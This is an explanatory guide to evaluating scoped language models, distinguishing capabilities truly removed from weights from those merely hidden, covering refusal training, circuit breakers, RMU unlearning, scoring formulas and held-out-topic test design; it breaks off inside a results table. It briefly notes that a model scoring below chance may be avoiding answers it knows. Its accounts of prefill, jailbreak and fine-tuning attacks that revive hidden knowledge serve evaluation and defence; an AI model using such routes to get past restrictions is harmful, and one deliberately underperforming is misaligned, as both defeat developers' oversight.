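# Testing whether a scoped language model has lost a capability or only hides it

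## What scoping is, and how a capability can be hidden without being removed

Scoping means restricting a language model to the knowledge and skills that its intended use needs. Developers usually start from a general model, trained on a large part of the internet, that can write code, summarise news or explain virology whether or not the product needs this. Some restrict it simply to keep a product on task, so that a shop's assistant doesn't give programming advice, for example. Others worry about misuse and want a public model to be unable to help with a weapon. The restricted model is the scoped model, and the one they started from is the original model.

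A scoped model can fail a question outside its job for two reasons, which can look identical on an ordinary test. The capability may have been removed from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A removed capability would have to be taught again. Or the capability may be hidden, meaning that the weights still hold it but something stops it from reaching the output. A different prompt or a little more training may bring a hidden capability back. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction between "erasure" and "obfuscation".

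### Two meanings of the word

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) defines scoping by behaviour. A scoped model has to recognise whether a query belongs to its domain, reject it if it does not, and answer as well as before if it does. Write $Q$ for all possible queries, $D_{rel}$ for the relevant ones, $R$ for the possible answers and $\bot$ for a rejection. The scoped model is a function $f: Q \to R \cup \{\bot\}$ with $f(q) \in R$ when $q$ is in $D_{rel}$, and $f(q) = \bot$ for every other query. Most chatbots already reject a small set of requests for safety reasons and accept nearly everything else, whereas a scoped model rejects most possible queries. The definition places no condition on the weights, so a model that could write an excellent sonnet but always declines to do so still satisfies it.

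Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, used "scoping" for something more demanding in a 2023 research agenda. He argued that a model in a high-stakes setting should know only what its application requires. His main reason is that developers cannot foresee every failure or attack, and a model that lacks a capability cannot misuse it, even in a failure nobody thought to look for. Training a model to refuse does not give the same assurance. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, who follow up this agenda, write that people can often reverse restrictions added by further training or get around them with attacks.

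Casper also distinguishes passive scoping from active scoping. In passive scoping, the developer specifies what the model is for and aims to remove everything else. In active scoping, the developer names a subject and aims to remove only that. Hernandez, in *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks* (an MIT thesis of 2025), compares passive scoping to the principle of least privilege in information security, under which a program gets only the permissions its task needs. With passive scoping, nobody has to predict the dangers. But the developer has to remove an enormous amount of material, and the permitted job may depend on some of it, since even a narrow assistant needs a broad command of language.

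The choice of strategy also changes what a tester has to examine. Active scoping gives the tester a named subject to examine, while passive scoping forbids everything outside the model's job, which the tester can only sample.

### A question the model could still answer

Take a chatbot that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative. Its developer has put a standing instruction in front of every conversation, telling the model to handle requests about sentiment and decline the rest. Developers call such an instruction a system prompt. A user asks for a sandwich recipe, and the bot replies that it cannot answer. (The recipe request comes from Yunis and colleagues, in the longer 2024 version of their paper.)

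That reply would score zero on a test of cookery. But the system prompt has not changed the model's weights, so if the original model could give the recipe, the scoped one will give it as soon as someone deletes the instruction. In this case, we don't need an experiment to know that the capability is only hidden.

The other methods do change the weights, or determine from the start what goes into them, and there the answer is much less obvious.

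### How the main methods work

Most of them rely on fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Training computes a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and nudges the weights in the direction that lowers it. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on instead. Where a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA uses

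$$W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is very small. In GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, one such square matrix is 12,288 wide and has about 151 million entries; at rank 4 the two add-on matrices have about 98,000 between them. Hu and colleagues shrank the file that stores a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes this way.

With LoRA, fine-tuning takes little compute, both for the developer who adds a restriction and for an evaluator or attacker who tries to undo one. Because $W_0$ never changes, anyone who holds the add-on can also subtract it and recover the original model exactly. Yunis and colleagues trained all their fine-tuned models with LoRA, so each one still contains the complete original.

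**Fine-tuning to refuse.** The developer collects in-scope requests paired with good answers and out-of-scope requests all paired with the same short refusal, then trains the model to produce those replies. The loss measures only how well the model produces them, not what else it could have written. Yunis and colleagues compared the model's activations at each position of a prompt before and after training. Activations, also called representations, are the intermediate values a network computes as it processes text. They found that refusal training changed the activations only in the last stretch of the prompt, which they think leaves "cracks" for an attacker.

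Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, similarly describe refusal training as adding a refusal state while leaving the harmful states reachable once something bypasses it. In their tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with refusal training, complied with 12.4% of harmful requests when nobody attacked it and 84.9% when the evaluators wrote the opening of its reply. The weights were the same in both conditions, so inability cannot explain most of the refusals in the unattacked test.

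**Circuit breakers.** This method, whose main form Zou and colleagues call representation rerouting, trains on the activations themselves. On text from the forbidden domain, one part of the loss pushes the new activations to be at right angles to the original ones. On permitted text, another part keeps them where they were:

$$\mathcal{L}_{s} = \max\{0, \cos(\mathrm{rep}_{orig}, \mathrm{rep}_{new})\}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{r} = \|\mathrm{rep}_{orig} - \mathrm{rep}_{new}\|_2 .$$

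A model that begins a harmful answer therefore fails to continue it coherently, whatever prompt led to it. Under the same attack, the Llama model complied with 84.9% of requests without this training and 3.3% with it. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) argues that the original claims may overestimate the method's robustness. Zou and colleagues present the method as removing the model's ability to produce harmful output, but the loss measures only whether the activations have moved. A model could score well on it with the knowledge intact and only the usual route to that knowledge blocked.

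**Gradient-based unlearning.** Unlearning is further training meant to delete chosen knowledge from a model. It needs a forget set, the material to remove, and usually a retain set, the material to keep. The simplest version reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. A later, related method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), also works on the model's outputs. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) contrasts this approach with editing the internal activations. The simplest version and NPO both make the model unlikely to reproduce the forget-set text, but it may still be able to state the same facts in other words.

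**RMU.** Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still counts among the most widely used unlearning methods, scrambles the model's activations on forbidden text. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They pick a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ at the start and keep it fixed. At one chosen layer, training then pulls the activation $M(t)$ of every forget-set token $t$ (a word or piece of a word) towards a scaled-up copy of that direction, and holds the activations on retain-set tokens near their original values:

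$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|M_{new}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\|_2^2}_{\text{forget set}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|M_{new}(t) - M_{orig}(t)\|_2^2}_{\text{retain set}} .$$

The constant $c$ sets how large the scrambled activations become, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the retain set gets. Later layers cannot process the scrambled activations, so the model gives a wrong answer or gibberish. Li and colleagues updated only three layers.

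RMU works well on the usual measures. Zephyr-7B, another small open model, fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. It lost only one point (58.1% to 57.1%) on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from the activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. That is some evidence that RMU does more than hide the knowledge. But they concede that, because it changes so few layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

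Later work mostly supports the concession. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears, the activations for all the following tokens in the prompt are distorted, so the model can fail a question because of one word in it. The analysis *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* found that clearing the "junk" from the activations restored much of the lost knowledge, though not all of it, so RMU seems to do some deeper damage. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the shallowness to RMU pushing mainly along the dominant directions of the model's activations, where changes are easy to reverse.

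**Filtering the training data.** The developer leaves out-of-scope material out of the data and trains a model from scratch, so that the model never learns the capability. This method is the most likely to produce a model that really lacks the capability, but Casper raises two doubts. A model may work out harmful things from data that looks harmless, and a model trained on heavily restricted data may be too weak to be useful. Filtering is also prohibitively expensive for anyone who already has a large trained model, which is why the cheaper methods exist. Those methods don't guarantee removal, so the evidence that they removed anything has to come from tests.

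### What a scoping method should achieve

Casper's agenda lists what a good scoping method would deliver, and the list also works well as a set of things to test. His example is dangerous biology, but cooking works just as well. Suppose a developer claims that a model has lost its knowledge of cooking.

- In ordinary conversation, the model should fail at cooking questions.
- It should still fail when the questions arrive in an unusual form, for instance in a language with little training text.
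- It should fail under attack, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that people design to get around a model's restrictions.
- Fine-tuning on a small amount of data should not bring the cooking back. This covers data about neighbouring subjects and also data that merely trains the model to be helpful.
- With pages of a cookbook in the prompt, the model may look things up or draw simple conclusions, but it should not become good at new cooking problems.
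- Nobody should be able to extract the knowledge from the model's internals, for example with a probe that separates recipes that would work from recipes that would not.
- The method should beat the trivial alternative of asking the original model to pretend it cannot cook. Casper regards this as a low bar.
- Permitted abilities should survive, including those close to the forbidden subject, such as the chemistry of food.

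A developer can check ordinary use and side effects with standard benchmarks, but a model that only hides its ability to cook can pass both checks. The items between these two help distinguish hiding from removal. Two of them are matters of degree, because any capable model will learn to cook from enough recipes in its training data or prompt. Success on those two must therefore mean that the scoped model learns no faster than a comparable model that was never taught cooking.

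The kind of capability the developer wanted to remove also matters. Casper distinguishes facts (the ingredients of a dish), skills (writing a certain kind of code) and tendencies (dishonesty). Facts are fairly easy to phrase as questions, but skills are harder to specify, and he knew of little work on removing skills from models.

A method can also remove too much, so side effects deserve as much attention as the attacks. RMU kept Zephyr-7B's scores on college biology and college computer science, but its scores on virology and computer security dropped sharply, including on introductory material that Li and colleagues had wanted to keep. They had used general encyclopaedia text as the retain set, which did not show where the hazardous part of a subject ended and the ordinary part began.

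## Deciding what claim is being tested, and against which reference

A developer who says that a model can't cook may mean that it refuses requests for recipes, or that nobody could easily train the recipes back into it. Casper's list includes both claims, which are very different. An evaluator has to know which claim the developer is making before choosing a test, because evidence that settles one may have almost no bearing on the other.

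### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Most statements about a scoped model amount to one of these, roughly from weakest to strongest:

- *The refusal claim*: the model declines out-of-scope requests.
- *The prompt claim*: no feasible prompt brings the capability out.
- *The zero-information claim*: the weights hold no information about it.
- *The cost claim*: restoring the capability costs as much as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it.

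The refusal claim is easy to check by asking ordinary out-of-scope questions and counting the refusals. The film-review bot passes this test because it refused to give a sandwich recipe.

The prompt claim depends heavily on the word "feasible". Somebody has to specify how many attempts an attacker gets, how much computing power they have, and how much they already know about the subject. A prompt that contains the recipe shouldn't count, because the test itself has then supplied the knowledge (information injection). Even then, testing can't prove the claim. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are vastly more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour an evaluator finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst behaviour that some prompt could produce.

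The list is only roughly in order. A model that never saw any cooking data should satisfy the prompt claim, but it may invent a recipe when someone asks for one, and then it fails the refusal claim. A model can also satisfy the cost claim but not the zero-information claim. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that some methods deliberately make further training slower or harder, so a model could be hard to retrain while its weights still hold every recipe. Conversely, a model with no information about a subject may still learn it quickly. A developer who wants several of these properties has to test for each.

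### What the attacker can reach

How strong a claim the developer needs depends mostly on who can do what to the model. Someone with only a chat window can try prompts, while the developer watches the traffic and adjusts its defences. A fine-tuning service gives more access. The customer uploads training examples, the developer trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer then chats with the copy, having changed its weights without seeing them. With open weights, anyone can download the model, train it further and edit its activations, and the developer cannot recall it. A leak or theft puts a closed model in the same position.

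| Claim | Access that threatens it | Tests that bear on it | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Chat, in ordinary use | Plain out-of-scope questions | The refusal rate the developer promises |
| Prompt | Chat, with effort | Prompt attacks, with changes to activations or weights as a stress test | Guessing, or a never-taught model |
| Zero information | Fine-tuning service or open weights | Retraining on some removed facts, then asking about others | Guessing, on facts nobody could work out |
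| Cost | Fine-tuning service or open weights | Fine-tuning while counting examples, steps and compute | A never-taught model under the same training |

The choice of test depends on what the attacker knows as well as what access they have. Deeb and Roger also match tests to threats, and they separate attackers who don't have the removed information from attackers who want to make the model useful again on a limited computing budget. The first group can succeed only if the weights still hold the information. The second group may already have the information, in cookbooks for example, and want a model that can work with it, so the speed of relearning matters most for them.

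Che and colleagues argue that even a company offering only a chat window should run tests that change the weights. They compare this to engineers designing buildings to carry several times the expected load. Nobody can search all prompts, so testing with a harsher attack gives some protection against prompts that nobody has thought of yet. Their data support this as a rule of thumb, since the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models. An evaluator should report a successful fine-tuning attack as evidence that the capability may remain in the model and that some prompt could elicit it, not as a refutation of the prompt claim.

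### What "no information" means

The zero-information claim needs a definition, since a model can give a wrong answer because it has learned the right one. Deeb and Roger offer one for single facts. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had instead been founded in 1949 and the training data reflected this. If unlearning removed the fact, the final weights should not be predictably different in the two cases. They can still differ because training involves chance, but the difference should not depend on the date.

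Formally, $Y$ is the answer, treated as a random variable, and $\theta$ is the model's weights after the original training. The weights depend on $Y$ because the model learned the date. $U$ is the unlearning process. It fully removes the information if and only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0 .$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

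$$I(U(\theta), Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid U(\theta)),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely dates make one bit. Imagine a large collection of unlearned models, half from a world with 1948 and half from a world with 1949. If the best possible examination of the weights can sort them no better than a coin toss, the mutual information is zero. If it sorts them perfectly, the mutual information is one bit. A method of reading the weights that gets the date right 90% of the time (and errs equally often in both directions) yields about 0.53 bits.

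On a question with two options, a method that gets the date right only 10% of the time reveals as much as one that gets it right 90% of the time, since anyone can reverse its answers. This is a problem for unlearning methods that penalize the correct answer. A model that always picks the wrong date, 1949, scores zero on the question but still reveals the right one. One method that Deeb and Roger tested trains the model on every incorrect option of a multiple-choice question, which in principle reveals the correct option by its absence. A score well below guessing is therefore evidence against the claim that no information remains.

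The definition works only for questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge is enough to rule out that the World Health Organization was founded a million years ago, and no unlearning method should have to remove that kind of common sense. The definition also suits dates and names much better than skills, because a question like "can this model debug a program?" has no single hidden answer.

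The other limit is that nobody can compute the quantity for a real model, because it concerns a distribution of training runs, most of which never happened. Deeb and Roger estimate it from accuracy after an attack. High accuracy on facts that can't be guessed shows that the information was there. If accuracy is near chance, the information is probably absent, but a better attack might have found it.

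### Three possible comparisons

Suppose a scoped model answers 31% of four-option cookery questions correctly. That score can't be interpreted on its own, and there are three obvious references to compare it with.

The original model is the easiest reference to obtain, since the developer already has it. If it scored 64%, scoping had a large effect. But this comparison can't show whether the effect was large enough, because it doesn't establish what the scoped model should score.

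Guessing gives a floor, here 25%. This is also easy to calculate, but only for questions with fixed options, not for a request like "write a recipe for four people". The floor can mislead in both directions. A model that has never read a recipe might beat 25% by using common sense to rule out the option with a kilogram of salt, while a model that still has all its knowledge can score exactly 25% by picking letters at random.

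The never-taught reference is a comparable model trained without the out-of-scope material. Unlike the other two references, it shows how a model performs when it has never learned that material. If it also gets 31%, then 31% is the score to expect on these questions without that knowledge. It also provides a baseline for relearning. Deeb and Roger's main objection to counting the steps or examples a model needs to relearn something is that the count alone can't distinguish hidden knowledge from new learning. If the never-taught reference takes 500 steps and the scoped model takes 20, there is reason to suspect that the scoped model had a head start.

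### The case for a retrained reference, and its cost

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, go further. They argue that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model, and should use other names for everything else. In their definition, $D$ is the full training data and $F$ is a precisely specified forget set. Exact unlearning turns a model trained on $D$ into one with the same distribution as models trained from scratch on $D \setminus F$, that is, on everything except $F$. The approximate version requires only that

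$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau ,$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ is the retrained one, $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution over possible training outcomes, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. The distance may concern the weights or only behaviour. The definition compares distributions because two training runs on identical data produce somewhat different models. In practice this means that a single reference run can mislead, and an evaluator should want some idea of how much the runs vary.

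Researchers usually measure forgetting by asking about the removed material and counting failures. A model that refuses every question scores better on this measure than a model that had never seen the material, which would still give some partly correct answers. The target for correctness should therefore be above zero, and it can be measured only on a model retrained without the material.

They also worry about capabilities that extend beyond the removed examples. In one of their cases, a company trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to remove them. The model might then fail on those exact problems but still be much better at mathematics because it trained on the solutions. Testing it on the removed problems would miss this. Detecting it requires new mathematics problems and a model retrained without the solutions for comparison, since some mathematical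 ability would have been there anyway.

Several common benchmarks fall short of this standard. TOFU, which uses invented authors, includes a retrained reference, but Yoon and colleagues observe that several later papers dropped it and only counted how often a model failed to reproduce the answers. They class WMDP, which has no retrained reference, as a measure of capability suppression.

The obvious objection is cost, the same one that makes filtering impractical for a model that already exists. An outside evaluator may not have the data or the training code either. Yoon and colleagues accept this, but reply that an ideal can be hard to reach and still be the right definition. Researchers who can't retrain should either name a substitute and explain what it approximates, or claim something weaker. They suggest three substitutes:

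- If the material entered during a late fine-tuning stage, repeat only that stage without it.
- Run the comparison on a smaller model.
- Use the strongest saved version of the model from before the material came in.

Each substitute has a weakness. An earlier version also lacks everything else the model learned later. Results on a small model may not carry over to a large one. Repeating a fine-tuning stage limits the test to knowledge learned in fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found signs that unlearning looks more robust for that knowledge than for knowledge from the original training.

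Yoon and colleagues define absence by a set of documents, while a scoping claim usually concerns a subject. A model retrained without one collection of cookbooks will still know plenty about cooking from novels, blogs and restaurant reviews. They regard this as correct behaviour for unlearning, since the model learned it from data that was allowed to stay, but it is a failure for someone who wants a model that can't cook. The never-taught reference for a scoping claim therefore has to omit the subject wherever it appears, and someone has to decide what counts as part of the subject, such as whether cooking includes food chemistry.

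With passive scoping, a reference model that has learned only the in-scope task doesn't work, because a model that had learned nothing except film reviews would barely understand the test questions. The workable option is probably to pick a few out-of-scope subjects and train a reference model that lacks only those.

None of this matters much for the refusal claim. Yoon and colleagues agree that keeping a model from answering is often enough when the goal is only to control its output. The retrained reference matters when a developer claims that a capability is gone from the weights.

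### One number for unlearning, and how it works

Che and colleagues used the cheaper references, the original model and guessing, to build a single score. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, aiming to remove the biology that WMDP tests, and asked how much hazardous knowledge each method removed and how much general ability it destroyed along the way. For an original model $M$ and an unlearned model $M'$,

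$$S_{unlearn}(M') = \frac{[S_{WMDP}(M) - S_{WMDP}(M')] - [S_{utility}(M) - S_{utility}(M')]}{S_{WMDP}(M) - S_{WMDP}(\mathrm{rand})} .$$

The first bracket is the fall in WMDP accuracy, which should be large, and the second is the fall in general usefulness, which should be small. The denominator is the largest fall that should be possible, from the original model's accuracy down to guessing. The original model scores 0 by definition. A model that drops to guessing on the biology questions and loses no general usefulness scores 1.

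Utility is a weighted average. MMLU and AGIEval, both multiple-choice tests, count for a quarter each. MT-Bench, which asks for long answers and so also measures fluency, counts for half. These are the figures for the original model and two of the methods:

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU | AGIEval | MT-Bench (out of 1) | Weighted utility | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.6525 | 0.00 |
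| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.6425 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.2725 | 0.09 |

Representation rerouting, the circuit-breaker method, cut WMDP accuracy by 0.44 and utility by 0.01. Guessing gives 0.25, so the denominator is $0.70 - 0.25 = 0.45$, and the score is

$$\frac{0.44 - 0.01}{0.45} \approx 0.96 ,$$

the best of the eight.

TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) is a method that tries to make a model resist later fine-tuning. It reduced WMDP accuracy by almost as much, 0.42. But utility fell by 0.38, mostly because the MT-Bench result collapsed from 0.78 to 0.12, and the score is

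$$\frac{0.42 - 0.38}{0.45} \approx 0.09 .$$

Che and colleagues also looked at the outputs and concluded that the TAR model had trouble producing fluent text at all. A model in that state fails biology questions for the same reason it fails everything else, so it isn't scoped. On WMDP scores alone, the two methods would have looked nearly equal.

So the score is good at catching broken models, but it can't distinguish hiding from removal, because Che and colleagues compute it before they attack anything. Under the strongest attack on its activations or weights, the representation-rerouting model went back up to 0.66 on WMDP, while the TAR model reached only 0.36. The original model would also score about 1.0 if it were made to pick letters at random whenever a question concerned biology, but it would still have all its knowledge, so the zero-information claim would be false.

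The formula also has two smaller problems. It gives extra credit for accuracy below chance, so a model with an accuracy of 0.20 and its utility intact would get about 1.11, even though it may well be avoiding answers it knows. And damage as local as RMU's to virology would barely change such broad averages. The score is a reasonable way to decide which models are worth attacking.

### What developers claimed in 2026

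Published claims about restricted models are often weaker than they sound. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to selected users. The headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes Fable 5 as lacking cyber capabilities, but the article's opening sentence reports only that it "will be blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 and hands certain risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic stated this in its own announcement.

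The successors work the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the pair as "sharing identical model weights". Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published standing instructions for another of its models, describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 similarly. The restriction on the Fable models is therefore a case of the refusal claim. Mythos users have access to the cyber capability, so no experiment is needed to show that it survives in the weights.

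The card for the 5.1 pair also touches on the prompt claim, reporting that Anthropic has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This wording is careful because it describes the result of a search and doesn't rule out a jailbreak that the search missed.

Claude Opus 4.7, from earlier in the year, is more interesting for scoping because Anthropic tried to change the model itself. ITPro quotes the company as saying that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the model's cyber ability was similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The reduction might have cancelled out gains that would otherwise have appeared, or it might have done very little. Comparing Opus 4.7 with a twin trained without the reduction would show which. Finding out whether any missing skill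 was gone or only hidden would take a separate test, an attempt to restore it by further training. It is unclear whether Anthropic ran either test.

A developer can also leave a skill out of training. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and it said much the same about Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 became good at these tasks anyway. On a test of finding and exploiting flaws in open-source software, it made some progress on 79.4% of targets, against 80% for Mythos 5 and 38.5% for Opus 4.8. It was clearly weaker at turning flaws into complete exploits, with 4 against 13 for Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found an early version of Opus 5 similar to Mythos 5 on simulated network attacks.

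Anthropic attributes the skill to general improvement and doesn't claim that Opus 5 lacks it. The case still matters for anyone who wants to infer from training data that a model lacks a capability. Leaving out targeted practice is a much weaker step than filtering a subject out of the data, and the card mentions filtering only in general terms, as part of data cleaning. The five cyber capability evaluations that Anthropic reports test the finished model without training it further, so they have no bearing on the cost claim.

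### Why the filters have to be off

Anthropic ran those cyber evaluations with the safeguards off, and anyone testing a scoped model should do the same. Opus 5 normally runs behind two layers of screening. A probe monitors the model's activations, and if it flags something, a separate language model helps decide whether to block the conversation. With the screening on, the model might fail a cyber task because it couldn't do it or because the screening stopped it, and the tester couldn't tell which from the score. The screening also applies only to people who use Anthropic's service, so someone who stole the weights could run the model without it.

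Handing requests to another model makes the confusion worse. An evaluator who sent biology questions to Fable 5 could unknowingly grade answers from Opus 4.8 and record them as Fable's.

To test the refusal claim, the evaluator should leave the filters on, because the goal is to measure what a customer would encounter. Anthropic divides its own testing this way, using Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying capability and Fable 5.1 to measure what the public gets. Its card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one place and more permissive safeguards in another, so a test report should list exactly which filters were off.

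Refusal training is harder to set aside because it is built into the weights. For this reason, developers sometimes keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, without safeguards. If the refusals come from general safety training rather than the scoping, the evaluator should apply the scoping method to a helpful-only version and test that. If refusal training is itself the scoping method, removing it would restore the original model, so the evaluator has to leave it in place and attack it.

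## Testing on topics the scoping method never saw

With most scoping methods, the developer supplies examples of requests to reject or text to forget, and hopes the restriction will extend to everything else outside the model's job. To show whether it does, a test has to include questions on topics those examples didn't cover.

Suppose a developer trains the film-review model on 2,000 off-topic requests, all about programming and arithmetic. Holding back a fifth of the requests for testing, as is standard in machine learning, catches a model that has merely memorised the rest. But the held-back requests cover the same two topics, so a model that has learned to refuse anything containing code or numbers will pass this test and still provide recipes. To catch this, the evaluator has to keep whole topics, such as cookery, out of the scoping data and then ask about them.

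In *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, Casper hoped that scoping would prevent unforeseen failures. A test that covers only the developer's list would also miss those failures.

### Three sets of held-out topics

An evaluator may need up to three sets, depending on what the developer restricted:

| Held-out set | Example | Desired result | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topics | Chess and tax law, for the film-review model | The model declines | Its refusal rate on listed topics |
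| Missing sub-topics | Pickling and grilling, for a model that should have lost all cookery but whose forget set covered only cakes and sauces | The model fails | A never-taught model |
| Permitted neighbours | Food chemistry and nutrition, for the same model | The model answers as well as before | The original model |

Tests on unrelated topics matter for passive scoping, where the model should decline nearly everything. Under active scoping, a model that has lost its knowledge of cooking should still play chess, so a chess test is an ordinary check for side effects.

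Missing sub-topics show whether the method removed a domain or only the part of it in the forget set.

Tests on permitted neighbouring topics can detect a restriction that spreads too far. The evaluator should keep some of these topics out of the retain set as well. If the developer trained the model to preserve food chemistry, a good score on food chemistry doesn't show that the model kept its knowledge of nutrition.

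Results from all the applicable test sets belong in the same report. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on chess and pickling, and only testing it on the permitted topics shows that it is useless.

### Building the sets

1. **Draw up the topic list.** It should come from something the scoping team didn't write, such as the contents pages of several textbooks. Topics need to be far enough apart that training on one reveals little about another. Cakes and biscuits are too close to put on opposite sides of the split.

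2. **Assign whole topics to scoping or testing.** A random draw is best, made separately within each of the sets above. The developer also needs a few topics for choosing settings. Yunis and colleagues, for example, tried seven learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and five training lengths before fixing their defaults. A topic that influenced such a choice has influenced the scoped model, even if no question about it appeared in the training data.

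3. **Remove near-duplicates.** Two questions can share a source, a template or a fact without sharing many words. The forget set may also cover a test topic by accident, as when a chapter on sauces explains how to pickle a cucumber. The evaluator should delete the passage or give up the topic. In one experiment, Yunis and colleagues accepted a single task and rejected others of the same type, and they left out of the rejected group the dataset from which the accepted task came.

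4. **Fix the sets before scoping begins.** Otherwise it is tempting to drop a topic once it turns out badly. The evaluator should also put every question to the original model at this stage. If the original model couldn't explain pickling, the scoped model's failure to explain it carries no information.

Unused questions from the listed topics are also useful. If a model refuses 60% of questions on unlisted topics, the method may work poorly everywhere, or it may work well on the listed topics but not generalise. The refusal rate on the unused questions from listed topics distinguishes these cases.

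### How many topics are enough

A thousand test questions sounds like plenty, but questions on the same topic tend to succeed or fail together. A model that gives out one recipe will probably give out the next. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between topics. With $k$ topics and $m$ questions on each, the test is worth about

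$$n_{eff} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent questions.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take 10 topics of 100 questions each and a correlation of 0.1. Then

$$n_{eff} = \frac{1000}{1 + 99 \times 0.1} \approx 92 .$$

If the model refuses about half the questions, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 0.10 ,$$

or 10 percentage points in each direction. Someone who treated the thousand questions as independent would report 3 points.

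Writing more questions on the same topics hardly helps, because with 10 topics and this correlation, $n_{eff}$ can never exceed $k/\rho = 100$. Spreading the same thousand questions over 50 topics, with 20 on each, raises it to about 345 and cuts the margin of error to about 5 points. So an evaluator with a fixed budget should usually use more topics and fewer questions per topic.

Nobody knows $\rho$ in advance, but the evaluator can avoid needing it by computing a refusal rate for each topic and treating the 10 rates as 10 observations. With so few observations, the multiplier should be 2.26 instead of 1.96, which widens the margin in the example to about 12 points. All of this assumes that the topics are a random sample of those the claim covers. If somebody picked 10 convenient topics by hand, the margin doesn't describe the uncertainty about the other topics.

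### A large gap between listed and unlisted topics

Yunis and colleagues built most of their test from a public collection of language tasks, which they sorted into categories such as summarisation, story composition and sentiment analysis. They added GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and Alpaca, a set of general requests. They trained by default on 2,048 requests to accept and 2,048 to reject, and tested on 256 unseen requests from each category.

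They compared six approaches: a system prompt, fine-tuning to refuse, circuit breakers, fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and a probe. DPO trains the model on pairs of replies to favour one over the other. The probe determines from the model's activations whether the model is allowed to answer. The other five approaches also kept the system prompt.

The first experiment tested Mistral-7B, Granite-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which come from three model families. Each model had to accept sentiment analysis and reject everything else, and four other categories served as examples of what to reject. A system prompt alone was inadequate. The other methods worked to varying degrees, and the best one depended on the model.

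The most useful numbers come from a second experiment on Mistral-7B with several permitted categories at once. In the classification-and-generation setting, the model had to accept six categories of language task and reject two, GSM8k and program execution (working out the result of a described function). The mathematics-and-programming setting swapped the two groups. These are the average percentages of requests that each method rejected:

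| Method | Language tasks permitted: permitted / listed / unlisted | Maths and programming permitted: permitted / listed / unlisted |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10 / 70 / 42 | 16 / 33 / 28 |
| Fine-tuning to refuse | 1 / 95 / 28 | 0 / 99 / 52 |
| DPO | 1 / 100 / 54 | 1 / 100 / 78 |
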